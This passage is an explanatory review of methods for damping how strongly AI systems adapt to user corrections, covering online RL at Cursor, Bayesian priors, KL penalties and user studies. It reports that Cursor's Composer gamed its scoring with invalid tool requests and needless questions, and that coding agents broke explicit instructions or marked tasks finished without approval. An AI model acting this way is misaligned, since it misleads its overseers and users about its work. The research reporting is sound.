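Cursor, which makes a code editor, changes its shared models much more often than is usual. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and learns from whether programmers accept its suggestions. Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a version and collect the data for the next training step. In September 2025, when the paper was written, most other companies released a new model only every few months.

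They illustrate the training with a simple reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and zero for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by showing only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. The reward that Cursor actually uses is more complicated. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them 28% more often.

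Cursor retrains its model every 1.5 to 2 hours, but not on single corrections. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day, or roughly 25 to 33 million between updates. Fewer contribute to each update, since many requests produce no suggestion and Cursor may not use them all, but one programmer's rejection still has a tiny effect.

Cursor later extended the approach to Composer, a model for longer programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report new versions as often as every five hours, each trained on billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. They don't say how many interactions this takes, but if an average interaction used 100,000 tokens, two billion tokens would come from 20,000 interactions. Cursor needs large batches because the signal is noisy, and it tests every new version before release.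 In A/B tests of one version, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies and 2.28% more of the model's edits stayed in the code.

Composer also learned to exploit flaws in Cursor's scoring. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a command to read a file. The model learned to make invalid requests on tasks where it was likely to fail, which kept it from getting a bad score. Later it learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user needless questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues corrected the first fault by counting invalid requests as failures. They noticed the second while monitoring how often the model edited code, and changed the reward. More data would not have fixed either fault, because the same flawed scoring applied to every batch.

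Keeping single corrections out of the shared model leaves other users with a known error until the next release, but Cursor has shown that this wait can be a few hours with enough data and automated tests. In an emergency, developers can also change the model's standing instructions, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

But few subjects produce millions of accept-or-reject decisions in two hours. If a dozen people a year correct a chatbot's account of a rare disease, their corrections may never form a batch large enough to affect the shared model, even if all of them are right. A developer would do better to have a specialist check those corrections than to wait for more.

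## The case for adapting by weighted and limited steps

The third position is that a system should respond to every correction, even the first, in proportion to the evidence it provides. A specialist's correction would count for more than a stranger's, and the system would revise a guess more readily than a belief based on thousands of cases. Obeying every correction at once wouldn't solve the problem of the rare disease, because the first person to dispute the chatbot's account could change it for everyone.

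People who hold this position have to say how much the model should change in response to each correction. Most methods for deciding this are older than today's language models. Some weigh the correction against what the model has already learned, and others only limit how far the model can change in one step.

### How much the existing belief counts

Suppose the writing assistant starts with a belief of 0.2 that its user will find any given 300-word email too long, because users in general complain about one such email in five. Its developer decides that this belief is worth k observations. The assistant then behaves as if it had already seen k emails from this user, of which 0.2k were too long. Three real emails, all of them too long, bring the belief to

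(0.2k + 3) / (k + 3)

The result depends heavily on k:

| Prior strength | After 1 complaint | After 3 complaints | After 10 complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 2 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| k = 20 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| k = 200 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.24 |

Every complaint raises the belief, but the user may not notice. If the assistant starts writing shorter emails only when the belief passes 0.5, it changes after two complaints when k = 2, 13 when k = 20 and 121 when k = 200.

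A developer with data from many users can estimate k from how much those users differ. Suppose each user has a personal rate of finding emails too long, and the rates follow a beta distribution, a standard description of how a proportion varies between people. If the rates have a mean of m and a variance of v, then

k = m(1 − m) / v − 1

If the mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.2, the variance is 0.04 and k is 3, so three complaints raise the belief to 0.60. If the standard deviation is only 0.05, k is 63 and the same complaints raise it to 0.24. The assistant should learn quickly from this user when people differ a lot, because the average user is then a poor guide to this one. Three complaints in a row are more likely to be chance when people are much alike. The developer of a new product has no data on how much its users differ and has to guess.

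The formula can also count emails the user accepted. If the user had accepted seven other long emails that week, and k is 2, the belief would be (0.4 + 3) / (2 + 10), or 0.28 instead of 0.68. But a busy person may accept an email without liking it. If the developer counts each silent acceptance as half an observation, the belief is 3.4 / 8.5, or 0.40. A developer can weight corrections in the same way, for instance by counting each correction from a specialist as five observations, though someone then has to decide who is a specialist.

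Within a conversation, a developer can't set k, because a language model's response to "too long" depends on its training. The formula above applies Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that, given evidence in their input, larger and more capable models follow this rule more closely. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models roughly followed the rule in games where players have incomplete information, but departed further from it as the interaction went on. A developer who relies on the model to weigh corrections sensibly should therefore be most careful about long conversations.

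### Imaginary occurrences of a word

EluciDebug, the email program from the hockey and baseball experiment, applies prior strength to single words. Its method, called naive Bayes, estimates how common a word is in each folder:

Pr(word | folder) = (p + F) / (Σp + ΣF)

F is the number of times the word occurs in the folder's training messages, and ΣF is the total for all words. The term p adds imaginary occurrences, usually one per word, so that words not yet seen in a folder don't get a probability of zero. When a user drags a word's bar upwards, Kulesza and colleagues' program increases p.

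Suppose the hockey folder's messages contain 200 words, two of them "ice", and the program tracks 100 different words with p = 1 for each. The probability of "ice" is (1 + 2) / (100 + 200), or 0.010. The user then raises p for "ice" to 10, which increases the probability to (10 + 2) / (109 + 200), or 0.039.

This one adjustment has a large effect because the classifier multiplies the probabilities of all the words in a message. If "ice" also has a probability of 0.010 in the baseball folder, it favoured neither sport before the adjustment. Now one occurrence favours hockey by almost 4 to 1, and two favour it by about 15 to 1. The adjustment also makes every other word in the hockey folder about 3% less probable, because it increases the denominator.

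Suppose the folder grows to ten times its size and "ice" stays equally common, so that F is 20 and ΣF is 2,000. With p still at 10, the probability falls to 30 / 2,109, or 0.014. The user's adjustment now has little effect, although the user hasn't withdrawn it. To prevent this, EluciDebug rescales the imaginary counts as the real ones grow. If it multiplies them all by ten, the probability is (100 + 20) / (1,090 + 2,000), which is 0.039 again.

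The developer's choice between these two behaviours should depend on what the user meant. If the user was predicting that "ice" would be common in hockey messages, 2,000 words of real messages have shown the prediction to be wrong, and the adjustment should fade. If the user wants messages about ice to go in the hockey folder whatever the past messages look like, more messages are no reason to override that wish. Kulesza and colleagues always keep the adjustment, which fits a program that sorts one person's email. It would be riskier in a shared model, where one user's mistaken prediction would keep its influence however much contrary data arrived.

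### Constraints and priors

A developer can also turn a correction into a constraint, a condition that the new model must meet. A constraint takes effect immediately and is easy to explain to the user who asked for it.

Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2009), in *Interacting Meaningfully with Machine Learning Systems*, tried this with suggestions that 13 students had written on printed emails. If a student had dismissed a word, the program deleted it from the classifier. If a student had called a word important, the classifier had to give it a positive weight for that folder, and the word had to predict the folder better than the ten best words the student hadn't chosen. The researchers could make the last two conditions stricter or looser.

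Researchers trained a classifier on 50 emails, applied students' suggestions about a further 11, and tested it on 371. On average it did worse than a plain classifier that used only the students' corrected folder labels. Accuracy was 5% lower when students had made their suggestions after seeing lists of keywords, and about 3% lower when they had seen a similar email instead.

Stumpf and colleagues found three causes. Students often chose obvious words, such as "enron" for the Enron News folder, which the classifier had already learned. Some chose too few words to matter among all those the classifier used. Other constraints made the classifier worse by forcing its remaining settings to poor values. Changing the strictness of the constraints made little difference, and the researchers found the right level "very difficult to set".

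The same suggestions were more useful when they influenced the program but were not binding. In a further experiment, the words the students chose formed a second classifier, which put each email in the folder with the most matching words. The program gradually added to its training set the emails that the two classifiers sorted most confidently. With the keyword suggestions, this method beat the plain classifier for 11 of the 13 students, and the largest gains came where the plain classifier had done badly. With the other suggestions, it was better for only seven of 12. Stumpf and colleagues proposed that a future version estimate each user's reliability and give less weight to users who are probably wrong.

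Kumar and colleagues made a more direct comparison, using topic models of 7,000 newspaper articles. Two of their systems turned requests into priors and a third turned them into constraints. A prior adds imaginary occurrences of a word to a topic, as EluciDebug does for a folder. A constraint can only move the word's real occurrences into the topic, so "injustice", a rare word in those articles, rose no higher than 631st in the law topic.

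Real users were expensive, so the researchers simulated two kinds. A "good" user tried to focus each topic on its main subject, and a "random" user made arbitrary changes. They ran each kind of request 100 times on each system. These are some of the average adherence scores, where 1 is perfect:

| Request | Constraints | Priors (two systems) |
|---|---|---|
| Add a word, good user | 0.86 | 0.98 and 0.98 |
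| Reorder words, good user | 0.19 | 0.56 and 0.44 |
| Create a topic, good user | 0.81 | 0.98 and 1.00 |
| Create a topic, random user | 0.08 | 0.98 and 1.00 |

The last row shows the danger of judging a system by adherence alone. When the random user asked for a topic made of unrelated words, the systems with priors built it almost perfectly, while the system with constraints mostly failed because no group of articles used those words together.

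Kumar and colleagues conclude that priors give users more control and constraints produce better topics, but their evidence for the claim about control is much stronger. They measured quality by coherence, which reflects how often a topic's top words occur together in Wikipedia, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average differences between the systems were all smaller than 0.001, and the results varied widely from one run to the next. When the good user removed a document, one of the systems with priors produced more coherent topics than constraints did.

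The priors in these simulations did little to damp the user's requests, because the systems calculated the size of each prior from the request. When a user added a word, the system gave it enough imaginary occurrences to match the topic's top word. When a user created a topic, each starting word got a prior of 100. A prior limits over-updating only if the developer bases its size on how strong the correction is as evidence. Otherwise the system still applies the correction immediately, although enough later data can still override it.

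### A cap on each step

Another approach is to limit the size of each change directly. *Online Passive-Aggressive Algorithms* (Crammer, Dekel and colleagues, 2006) describes a family of methods for classifiers that learn from one example at a time. A classifier that sorts messages into two folders gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a message, and chooses one folder if the total is positive and the other if it is negative. The margin is this total, with its sign reversed if the correct folder is the negative one, so a positive margin always means the classifier was right.

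The method aims for a margin of at least 1, so that the classifier is right with some confidence. Any shortfall is the loss:

loss = max(0, 1 − margin)

If the loss is zero, the weights stay as they are, which is the passive part. If not, the basic method makes the smallest change to the weights that brings the margin up to 1. It adds or subtracts the same amount for each word in the message, multiplied by how often the word occurs. This amount is the step:

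step = loss / squared length

The squared length of a message is the sum of its squared word counts, so a message of three different words has a squared length of 3. The margin changes by the step times the squared length.

Suppose a message of three words has a margin of −0.5. The loss is 1.5 and the step is 0.5, so the margin rises by 1.5 to exactly 1. A single correction fixes the error completely. The trouble, as Crammer and colleagues point out, is that a single wrong label can also move the weights a long way in the wrong direction and cause several further mistakes. They therefore add a cap, C, which they call the aggressiveness parameter:

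step = min(C, loss / squared length)

With C = 0.1, the step is 0.1 and the margin rises by only 0.3, from −0.5 to −0.2. The classifier still puts the message in the wrong folder, so the user has to repeat the correction. The second correction raises the margin to 0.1, and the classifier puts the message in the right folder.

Requiring users to repeat a correction protects against mistakes. Suppose a similar message is in the right folder with a margin of 1, and the user accidentally moves it to the wrong one. Without the cap, the classifier would fully adopt the error, and the margin would fall from 1 to −1. With the cap, the margin falls only to 0.7, and it would take four such mistakes to change the folder. Whether the cap is worthwhile depends on how often users are wrong and how much they mind repeating themselves.

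The cap restrains some corrections more than others. If the message has a squared length of 30 instead of 3, the uncapped step is 0.05, which is already below the limit, and the correction takes full effect. Developers can avoid this difference by scaling all messages to the same length first. Crammer and colleagues also give a smoother version:

step = loss / (squared length + 1 / (2C))

In the three-word example with C = 0.1, this step is 1.5 / 8, or about 0.19, and the margin rises from −0.5 to 0.06. A worse error gets a larger step, whereas under the fixed cap it might get the same step as a milder error.

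### Staying close to the old model

A language model has billions of weights, and a small change in them can have a large effect on what it writes. Developers therefore often limit the change in its output instead. For any request, a model gives each possible reply a probability. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old one's:

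KL(new, old) = Σ new(x) × ln(new(x) / old(x))

where the sum runs over all possible replies x. It is zero if the two models are identical.

Suppose the only two replies are a short email and a long one, and the old model writes the short one 20% of the time. If a new model raises that share to 50%, the divergence is 0.22, and at 80% it is 0.83. The second change is twice as large as the first, but its divergence is almost four times as large.

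During training, developers subtract this divergence from the reward:

average reward − β × KL(new, old)

The number β sets how much reward the model must gain to justify a given departure. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) added this penalty to a model trained on people's judgements, partly to keep it from producing text for which its reward was no longer a valid guide. The penalty was also meant to keep the model's writing coherent and on topic, since the researchers had asked people to judge only style.

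Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show what happens without the penalty. The best strategy is then to produce only the single reply with the highest reward, even if the reward describes people's wishes perfectly. An assistant rewarded for brevity would settle on one very short email. With the penalty, the best new model is

new(x) ∝ old(x) × exp(reward(x) / β)

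The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", and the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. In the email example, suppose the short reply has a reward of 1 and the long one 0. With β = 5, the probability of a short reply rises from 0.20 to 0.23. With β = 1 it rises to 0.40, and with β = 0.25 to 0.93.

Korbak and colleagues read this formula as another case of Bayes' theorem, with the old model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence. On this reading, β has much the same role as k, and they concede that the theory gives little guidance on how to set β.

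In the formula with k, three complaints move the belief less than thirty do, but the KL formula doesn't include the number of complaints. A reward of 1 for short emails moves the model equally far whether the developer derived it from three complaints or three million. To make the model respond in proportion to the evidence, the developer has to shrink the reward or raise β when there is little evidence.

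A limit on KL divergence should also reduce instability. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained models on new tasks and measured how much of their earlier ability they lost. The divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small test network and 71% in language models. For the small network, they also calculated which of many equally correct sets of answers was closest to what the network already did. Training on that set caused the least forgetting of any method they tried. This suggests responding to a correction with the smallest change that does what the user asked, which is also the principle behind the passive-aggressive step.

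The relationship between divergence and forgetting is less reliable elsewhere. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between the two, and a larger divergence didn't always mean more forgetting. Developers still need to test the model on other tasks, even if the divergence is small.

The penalty can be stronger where the old model was more certain. In experiments with addition problems, *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) weighted it this way and got better results than with the standard penalty. A model trained this way changes most readily where the old model was least certain. This resembles giving each belief its own k, but it also makes the old model's confident errors harder to correct.

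A developer can also base the size of a change to a language model on what the user wrote. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) show a model the user's next message and measure how this changes the probability of each word piece in the reply it has already given. Training then makes pieces that became less likely rarer in future replies and pieces that became more likely more common. If the user asks for a formal rewrite of an email, words such as "Hey" and "Just" become much less likely. If the user instead asks what 27 times 4 is, the probabilities hardly change, so the model hardly changes.

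This method gives irrelevant messages little weight, but a clear and confident mistaken message can change the probabilities as much as a valid correction. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't by itself distinguish benign messages from hostile ones.

*Different Feedback, Different Updates* combines a similar method with a restraint. For lasting changes to the default behaviour, it trains the model to minimise

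KL(new, corrected) + λ × KL(new, old)

where "corrected" is how the model would respond if it could see the user's correction. The first term draws the model towards the corrected behaviour and the second holds it near the old behaviour. Suppose the old model writes a short email 20% of the time, and would do so 90% of the time after reading the complaint. With λ = 0 the new model goes all the way to 90%. With λ = 1 it stops at 60%, and with λ = 3 at 38%. In logs from real users, about 38% of the parts of messages gave no reliable indication of what the model should do instead, and so caused no such change.

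### Counting the same evidence twice

All these calculations go wrong if the system treats its own opinion as independent evidence when a user repeats it. Suppose a program tells a user that a word is probably important, and the user, partly persuaded, agrees. If the program counts that agreement as new support, it counts its original data twice.

Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017), in *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*, worked out a correction for this. They assume that a user starts from the probability on the screen and adjusts it in the light of what they personally know. The program can then recover the user's own contribution by dividing the answer by the probability it showed:

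user's own evidence ∝ user's answer / machine's probability

It does the same for the opposite possibility, that the word doesn't matter, and compares the two results.

Suppose the program shows a probability of 0.8 for "important" and the user answers 0.9. Dividing the user's probability by the program's gives 1.125 for "important" (0.9 / 0.8) and 0.5 for "unimportant" (0.1 / 0.2), so the user's own knowledge favours "important" by 2.25 to 1. Multiplying this by the program's odds of 4 to 1 gives 9 to 1, which is the 0.9 that the user stated. A program that treated the answer as independent of the figure it had shown would multiply 4 by 9 and reach odds of 36 to 1, or a probability of 0.97. If the user had left the figure at 0.8, that program would still have raised its probability to 0.94, whereas a program that first divided out its own estimate would have stayed at 0.8.

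Daee and colleagues tested the idea with 48 students and researchers, but excluded three who skipped most questions or finished too fast. The task was to predict the star ratings of kitchen products from their reviews. Participants used sliders to judge how relevant each of 70 keywords was. The sliders started at the machine's estimates for 22 participants and at zero for the other 23.

The program's mean squared error, the average of its squared prediction errors, was 1.835 without help from people. Adding the answers of the 22 people who had seen its estimates reduced the error to 1.744, and removing the double counting reduced it to 1.705. This correction improved the result for all 22 people.

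The researchers acknowledge that the formula's assumption is doubtful, because people don't combine probabilities so neatly. Ten of the 22 participants said they hadn't paid much attention to the machine's estimates. If one of them independently answers 0.8 when the screen shows 0.8, that answer confirms the estimate, but the formula wrongly discards it. The correction still helped these participants' models, though less on average than it helped the others'.

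The same problem can arise with a writing assistant. If it drafts a 300-word email and the user cuts it to 250, the user might have preferred 150 but was working from the draft on the screen. If the assistant then says that the user likes emails of about 250 words and the user doesn't object, that is only weak evidence that the claim is right. The assistant should record what it showed the user before each correction, because otherwise it can't distinguish agreement with its own output from independent evidence of what the user wants.

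### Repetition, fading and undo

The simplest form of damping is to wait until the user repeats a correction before adapting to it. If one correction in ten is mistaken and the mistakes are independent, two corrections will both be mistaken only one time in a hundred. But a user who misunderstands something on Monday will probably still misunderstand it on Wednesday, so requiring repetition protects better against slips than against false beliefs. It also discourages users who would give up if their first correction had no effect.

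A system can partly avoid this drawback by adapting within the conversation sooner than it updates the user-specific store. For example, it can shorten the current email after the first complaint and save a lasting preference only after the second or third.

Old corrections may also need to lose influence, because people change their minds. One way to do this is to halve a correction's weight at regular intervals. With a half-life of 30 days, each of the three complaints counts as a quarter of an observation after 60 days. If k is 2, the belief that 300 words is too long falls from 0.68 to (0.4 + 0.75) / 2.75, or 0.42. After 120 days it is 0.27, close to its starting value of 0.2.

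Letting a learned preference fade with time can undo a successful correction. If the assistant shortens its emails and the user is satisfied, the complaints stop. Without new evidence, the preference fades and the assistant goes back to writing long emails. To prevent this, a developer can count each short email the user accepts as weak support for the preference, or weaken the preference only when something contradicts it.

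Kleine Buening and colleagues tested the second kind of change with simulated users. A model learned one writing style over 250 interactions, and then the user's preference switched to the opposite style. The model soon reversed what it had learned, without any rule about the age of corrections. In another test, with three compatible preferences, the model kept the earlier ones as it learned the later ones.

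Undo lets a developer use larger steps, because a mistake lasts only until the user notices and reverses it. How well it works depends on how the system stores corrections. If it stores counts, the program can subtract the withdrawn correction. If the user withdraws one of the three complaints and k is 2, the belief goes from 0.68 to 2.4 / 4, or 0.60. In a passive-aggressive classifier, each step depends on the errors left by the steps before it, so subtracting an old step doesn't give the classifier that would have existed without it. The developer would have to restore an earlier copy and replay the later corrections. Undo also doesn't help when the user can't see the change, for example when a complaint about an email makes next month's report worse.

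### When a small response looks like none

The main objection to damping is that it makes users feel ignored. In the capped example, the first correction moved the margin more than halfway to the point where the message would change folders, but the user saw only that the message was still in the wrong one. Research on thermostats suggests that people stop correcting a system that seems to ignore them, so even a carefully chosen small step may discourage the user from making another correction.

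Defenders of damping reply that the system can tell the user what it changed. When a user points at one of EluciDebug's arrows, a note shows the size of the change, such as "Confidence increased by 9%". A writing assistant could tell the user that it has cut emails from 300 words to 225, and ask whether to go further and whether to shorten reports too. The user's answers would supply the amount and scope that "too long" leaves out.

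The system can also show why it didn't do everything the user asked. Kumar and colleagues end by asking how a model should indicate that a user's wishes don't fit the data. In their example, the system could show the user that "injustice" occurs in too few articles to rank near the top of the law topic. The user could then accept this or insist on the change.

These messages would have to be accurate, which is easier to ensure with some models than with others. A naive Bayes classifier can calculate exactly how an adjustment affects every word and message. When a language model's weights change, a developer can only compare its output before and after on a sample of tasks, which may miss a change that the user later finds.

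## Whether users want every correction to take effect at once

People who argue for obeying every correction assume that users mind when a system only partly does what they ask. *Digging into user control* describes an experiment that tests this by giving people three topic-model systems that obey to different degrees. Two use priors and one uses constraints, and Kumar and colleagues had earlier tried all three on simulated users.

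### Three systems that obeyed to different degrees

The researchers hired 100 people through the freelance marketplace Upwork and asked them to imagine writing a travel blog post about common complaints from air passengers. Each person received a model that had sorted about 9,000 negative tweets about airlines into ten topics, and spent 20 to 45 minutes improving it. They could add, remove or reorder a topic's words, remove tweets from it, ban a word from every topic, or merge, split, create and delete whole topics. The researchers excluded five people who had often misreported which tools they used, leaving 95.

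For changes to a topic's words, they measured adherence using Kumar and colleagues' ratio of actual to requested change in rank. For a new topic, adherence was the share of the user's starting words that appeared in the result. Deleting a topic or banning a word always worked, so those requests scored 1. A person's overall adherence was the average over all their requests.

To calculate instability, the researchers looked at the topics the user hadn't touched and compared the top 20 words of each before and after the change:

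instability = words that dropped out of the untouched lists / all words in those lists

If a user edits one topic out of ten, an instability of 0.12 means that about 22 of the 180 words in the other nine lists disappear.

| Average | Priors, first system | Priors, second system | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adherence | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Instability | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Seconds per update | 15 | 20 | 19 |
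| "The tool made the changes I asked it to make" (out of 7) | 5.5 | 5.7 | 4.6 |

Users noticed that the system with constraints followed their instructions less closely, especially when they could easily check the result. Its adherence score for moving a word up or down a list was only 0.06, against 0.67 and 0.53 for the other systems, and its users rated it much lower on this. It also left out almost half of the starting words when users created a topic, but missing words are harder to spot, and users rated it about as highly on this task as the systems that had included every word.

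Noticing the problem didn't make people much unhappier. The three groups did not differ significantly in frustration, trust, confidence or how easy they found the task. People using constraints finished sooner, after 31 minutes on average, compared with 33 and 35 for the other groups. The researchers suggest that some of them gave up because the system seemed unresponsive. The finishing times are weak evidence for this, since the instructions asked everyone to spend about 30 minutes.

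When asked what they disliked, 42 of the 95 people mentioned slowness and 21 mentioned a lack of control. Even the fastest system took three times as long to update as Crayons, the image classifier from 2003. Responses were also faster in the tutorial than in the real task, and one participant complained that this had raised expectations.

Of the few people who mentioned instability, two disliked it and two liked it. One thought it was "cool" that a word list rearranged itself after an addition, while another was annoyed to find a deleted word in a later topic. The second system with priors made a quarter as many unrequested changes as the others, but its users did not report significantly fewer.

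None of the three systems had an adherence of 1, so the experiment can't show whether users would have preferred that to 0.84. It does show that people can accept a system that falls somewhat short of their requests, at least for half an hour on a paid task.

### Whether the users improved their models

Of the 95 participants, 98% said their final model was better than the one they started with, but only 42% had improved it by the researchers' measure of quality. At least 53 people therefore believed their model had improved when, by that measure, it had not.

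The measure was coherence, the Wikipedia-based score that Kumar and colleagues had also used. It suits this task badly. Many words in the tweets don't appear in the Wikipedia text. Coherence also doesn't account for which tweets belong to a topic, although removing tweets was the most common change people made. The score is also averaged over all ten topics, while someone writing a blog post may care about only four or five.

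Suppose a model has two topics about lost luggage, each with a sensible list of words. Merging them makes the set of topics more useful, but average coherence may stay the same or fall. Participants named merging as the most useful tool far more often than any other, and one explained that several topics had meant the same thing.

The users' verdict is not reliable either. They were judging their own work, and 98% of them gave the same answer, so their answers can't be used to tell good models from bad ones. Nobody wrote the blog post, and the researchers did not ask other people to compare the models without knowing which came first. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether most users helped or harmed their models.

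It does show that users' satisfaction is a poor test of whether a correction worked. A developer would have learned almost nothing from this group's ratings about how strongly to apply corrections.

### Asking people for feedback

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, found that asking users for feedback reduced their trust in the system. The researchers had expected users to trust a system more when it accepted their corrections and then improved, as they should if they value having their corrections obeyed.

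Their 153 participants checked 90 photographs in three rounds of 30. A program had supposedly drawn a box around every human face. One group corrected the boxes, and the researchers told them that the program would learn from their corrections between rounds. The other group only marked each result as right or wrong, for the researchers' use. In fact there was no program. The researchers had drawn all the boxes by hand, with mistakes in 18 of the 90 photographs, and varied only when the mistakes appeared:

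| Accuracy | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Constant | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Falling | 90% | 80% | 70% |

The people who corrected the boxes trusted the program less and thought it less accurate than those who only marked results. This was true even when accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, so that the program seemed to be learning from their corrections. They noticed the improvement, and were more likely than people who saw constant accuracy to say that the program had used their corrections properly.

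Honeycutt and colleagues suspect that fixing a mistake makes it more memorable, because drawing a box around a missed face takes more effort than glancing at a correct result. Another possible cause is that only the group that made corrections had to wait 45 seconds between rounds while the program pretended to update. The topic-model study suggests that people dislike waiting. The effect was modest, accounting for about 5% of the variation in trust, and it may not apply where people correct only the mistakes they care about.

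In another experiment from 2020, the chance to give feedback made people trust a poor model more. In *No Explainability without Accountability*, Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues tested whether explanations make people want to correct a model, and whether it frustrates them if they can't. They showed 180 people 20 emails that a classifier had sorted into hockey and baseball. Half saw the three words that had most influenced each decision. Within each half, a third could give no feedback, a third could correct or confirm the label, and a third could name three words that the classifier should use. Another 180 people did the same with a better classifier.

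With the poor classifier, explanations exposed its bad reasons, which made people more frustrated and less trusting. Being able to give feedback had the opposite effect. People reacted worst when they saw an explanation but couldn't respond to it. With the better classifier, neither explanations nor feedback significantly affected frustration, but asking people for words without showing them an explanation reduced trust.

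People rated the ability to give feedback as very important whether or not they had seen explanations, at 6.4 out of 7 for the poor classifier and 6.3 for the better one. The researchers did not find that explanations make people want to correct the classifier, but the scores were so close to the maximum that explanations could hardly have raised them.

Participants knew that their feedback would not change the classifier during the experiment, but Smith-Renner and colleagues told them it would take effect afterwards. The researchers later applied each person's feedback to a copy of the classifier to see what effect it would have had. They added labels as 20 new training examples. When the feedback was about words, they raised each word's weight by 20% for the sport the person had chosen and lowered it by 20% for the other.

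| Classifier | Accuracy before | After labels | After words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor (16 training emails) | 76.5% | 83.6% | 86.2% |
| Better (200 training emails) | 94.4% | 95.1% | 95.8% |

Feedback helped the poor classifier a great deal and the better one only slightly. Explanations made almost no difference to how useful the feedback was.

The two experiments found different results on trust partly because they measured it at different times. The people sorting emails gave their ratings before they could see any result of their feedback, so their ratings may have reflected hope. The people checking faces gave theirs after two supposed updates, when they were still finding mistakes. The results on perceived accuracy are more similar, since people who suggested words to the poor classifier thought it was less accurate than people who gave no feedback did.

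### What people expect of a machine they teach

Many people expect a model to improve even if nobody corrects it. After the first email experiment, the researchers showed participants an email that the classifier had got wrong and asked how it would label the same email now. Among those who had given feedback, 82% thought it would get the email right, as did 53% of those who had given none. Only eight of the 60 people who had given no feedback explained that the classifier had nothing to learn from, while 17 thought it would learn from its own mistakes.

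People also expected about as much improvement from the better classifier as from the poor one (average ratings of 5.0 and 5.2 out of 7), although the better one had far less room to improve. Users with such expectations may be disappointed even when a system has responded to a correction as well as it could.

Misunderstandings also affect how people teach. *Crowdsourcing the Perception of Machine Teaching* (2020), a study of people training an image classifier, reports that some thought consistent teaching meant repeatedly giving identical examples. Others thought the machine could reason about what it saw. If the person with the long emails repeats "too long" because they believe a machine learns by repetition, three complaints may be little more evidence than one.

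According to research reviewed in *Exploring Machine Teaching with Children* (2021), non-experts are more satisfied with the models they train than experts are, and trust them more. Mishra and Rzeszotarski (2023), in *Human Expectations and Perceptions of Learning in Machine Teaching*, studied how non-experts' expectations and their impressions of what the machine is learning affect whether teaching succeeds. Hou and Broekens (2025) note that researchers have paid little attention to how people judge whether a machine is learning, or to how that judgement changes the way they teach.

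### Correcting coding agents and chat assistants

The 2020 experiments lasted less than an hour and used simple models. Records of people working with coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands, show what users do when the work is their own.

In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents from programmers who had agreed to share them. Users of Claude Code interrupted the agent or objected to its work on about half of their prompts, while the agent stopped to ask a question in only about 3% of turns. Most of the sessions still went fairly well, with a language model rating 87.5% of them at 50 or more out of 100. These users seem to treat correction as a normal part of the work, and they don't leave the first time something goes wrong. But they were early adopters and probably more patient than most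 people.

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 sessions, some from an earlier version of the same collection. They found 16,118 cases in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 38% of these, the agent had broken an explicit instruction. Some agents kept asking for confirmation, or marked tasks as finished without approval, after the developer had repeatedly told them not to.

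The records showed the outcome of only 9% of the problems. The agent fixed 91% of these after the developer objected, and the developer took over the work in 6%. The 6% figure is probably too low, because developers can repair the code by hand without sending a message. A session was also more likely to have a problem if the previous session on the same project had one (52%, compared with 34% if it did not). This could be because agents forget corrections or because some projects are difficult.

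It is unclear how often people have to repeat themselves because an agent has lost track of what they said. *PersonaForge* (2026), which searched sessions for words that signal a correction, found more complaints about lost context than about wrong approaches, bad formatting, ignored instructions and invented facts combined. Tang and colleagues, who had a language model read each session as a whole, attributed only 4% of problems to lost context and far more to agents not following instructions they had clearly received.

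Storing a correction does not solve that second problem. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six models would follow corrections that users had given to coding agents in earlier tasks. With no record of the corrections, the models complied 32% of the time. A memory system that retrieved past corrections raised this only to 43%, and putting every rule directly into the model's input raised it to 55%. Compliance was highest, at 70%, when the rules included the conditions under which they applied and a checker tested the agent's work against them. The test was small, with 29 preferences across 19 tasks.

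In some of the failures, the agent acknowledged the correction or repeated the rule in its plan, then broke it. A message such as "I'll keep emails short from now on" may reassure the user, but the user can't tell whether the agent will do so until the next email arrives.

Users of chat assistants complain much less. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had language models examine 100,000 conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. In 79% of the conversations where something went wrong, the user gave no sign of it. The most common pattern was for the user to leave. Many of these users never sent a second message, so some may have stopped because they had what they needed. But even in longer conversations, users did not complain about half of the failures.

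Potts and Sudhof (2026) found in *A paradox of AI fluency* that 59% of the failures the most skilled users encountered were visible in the conversation, compared with 12% for the least skilled. The corrections a company collects therefore come disproportionately from people who are good at using AI. A system that waits for repeated complaints may never adapt to less skilled users, and acting on every complaint at once wouldn't help them much either, because they rarely complain.

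### A way back

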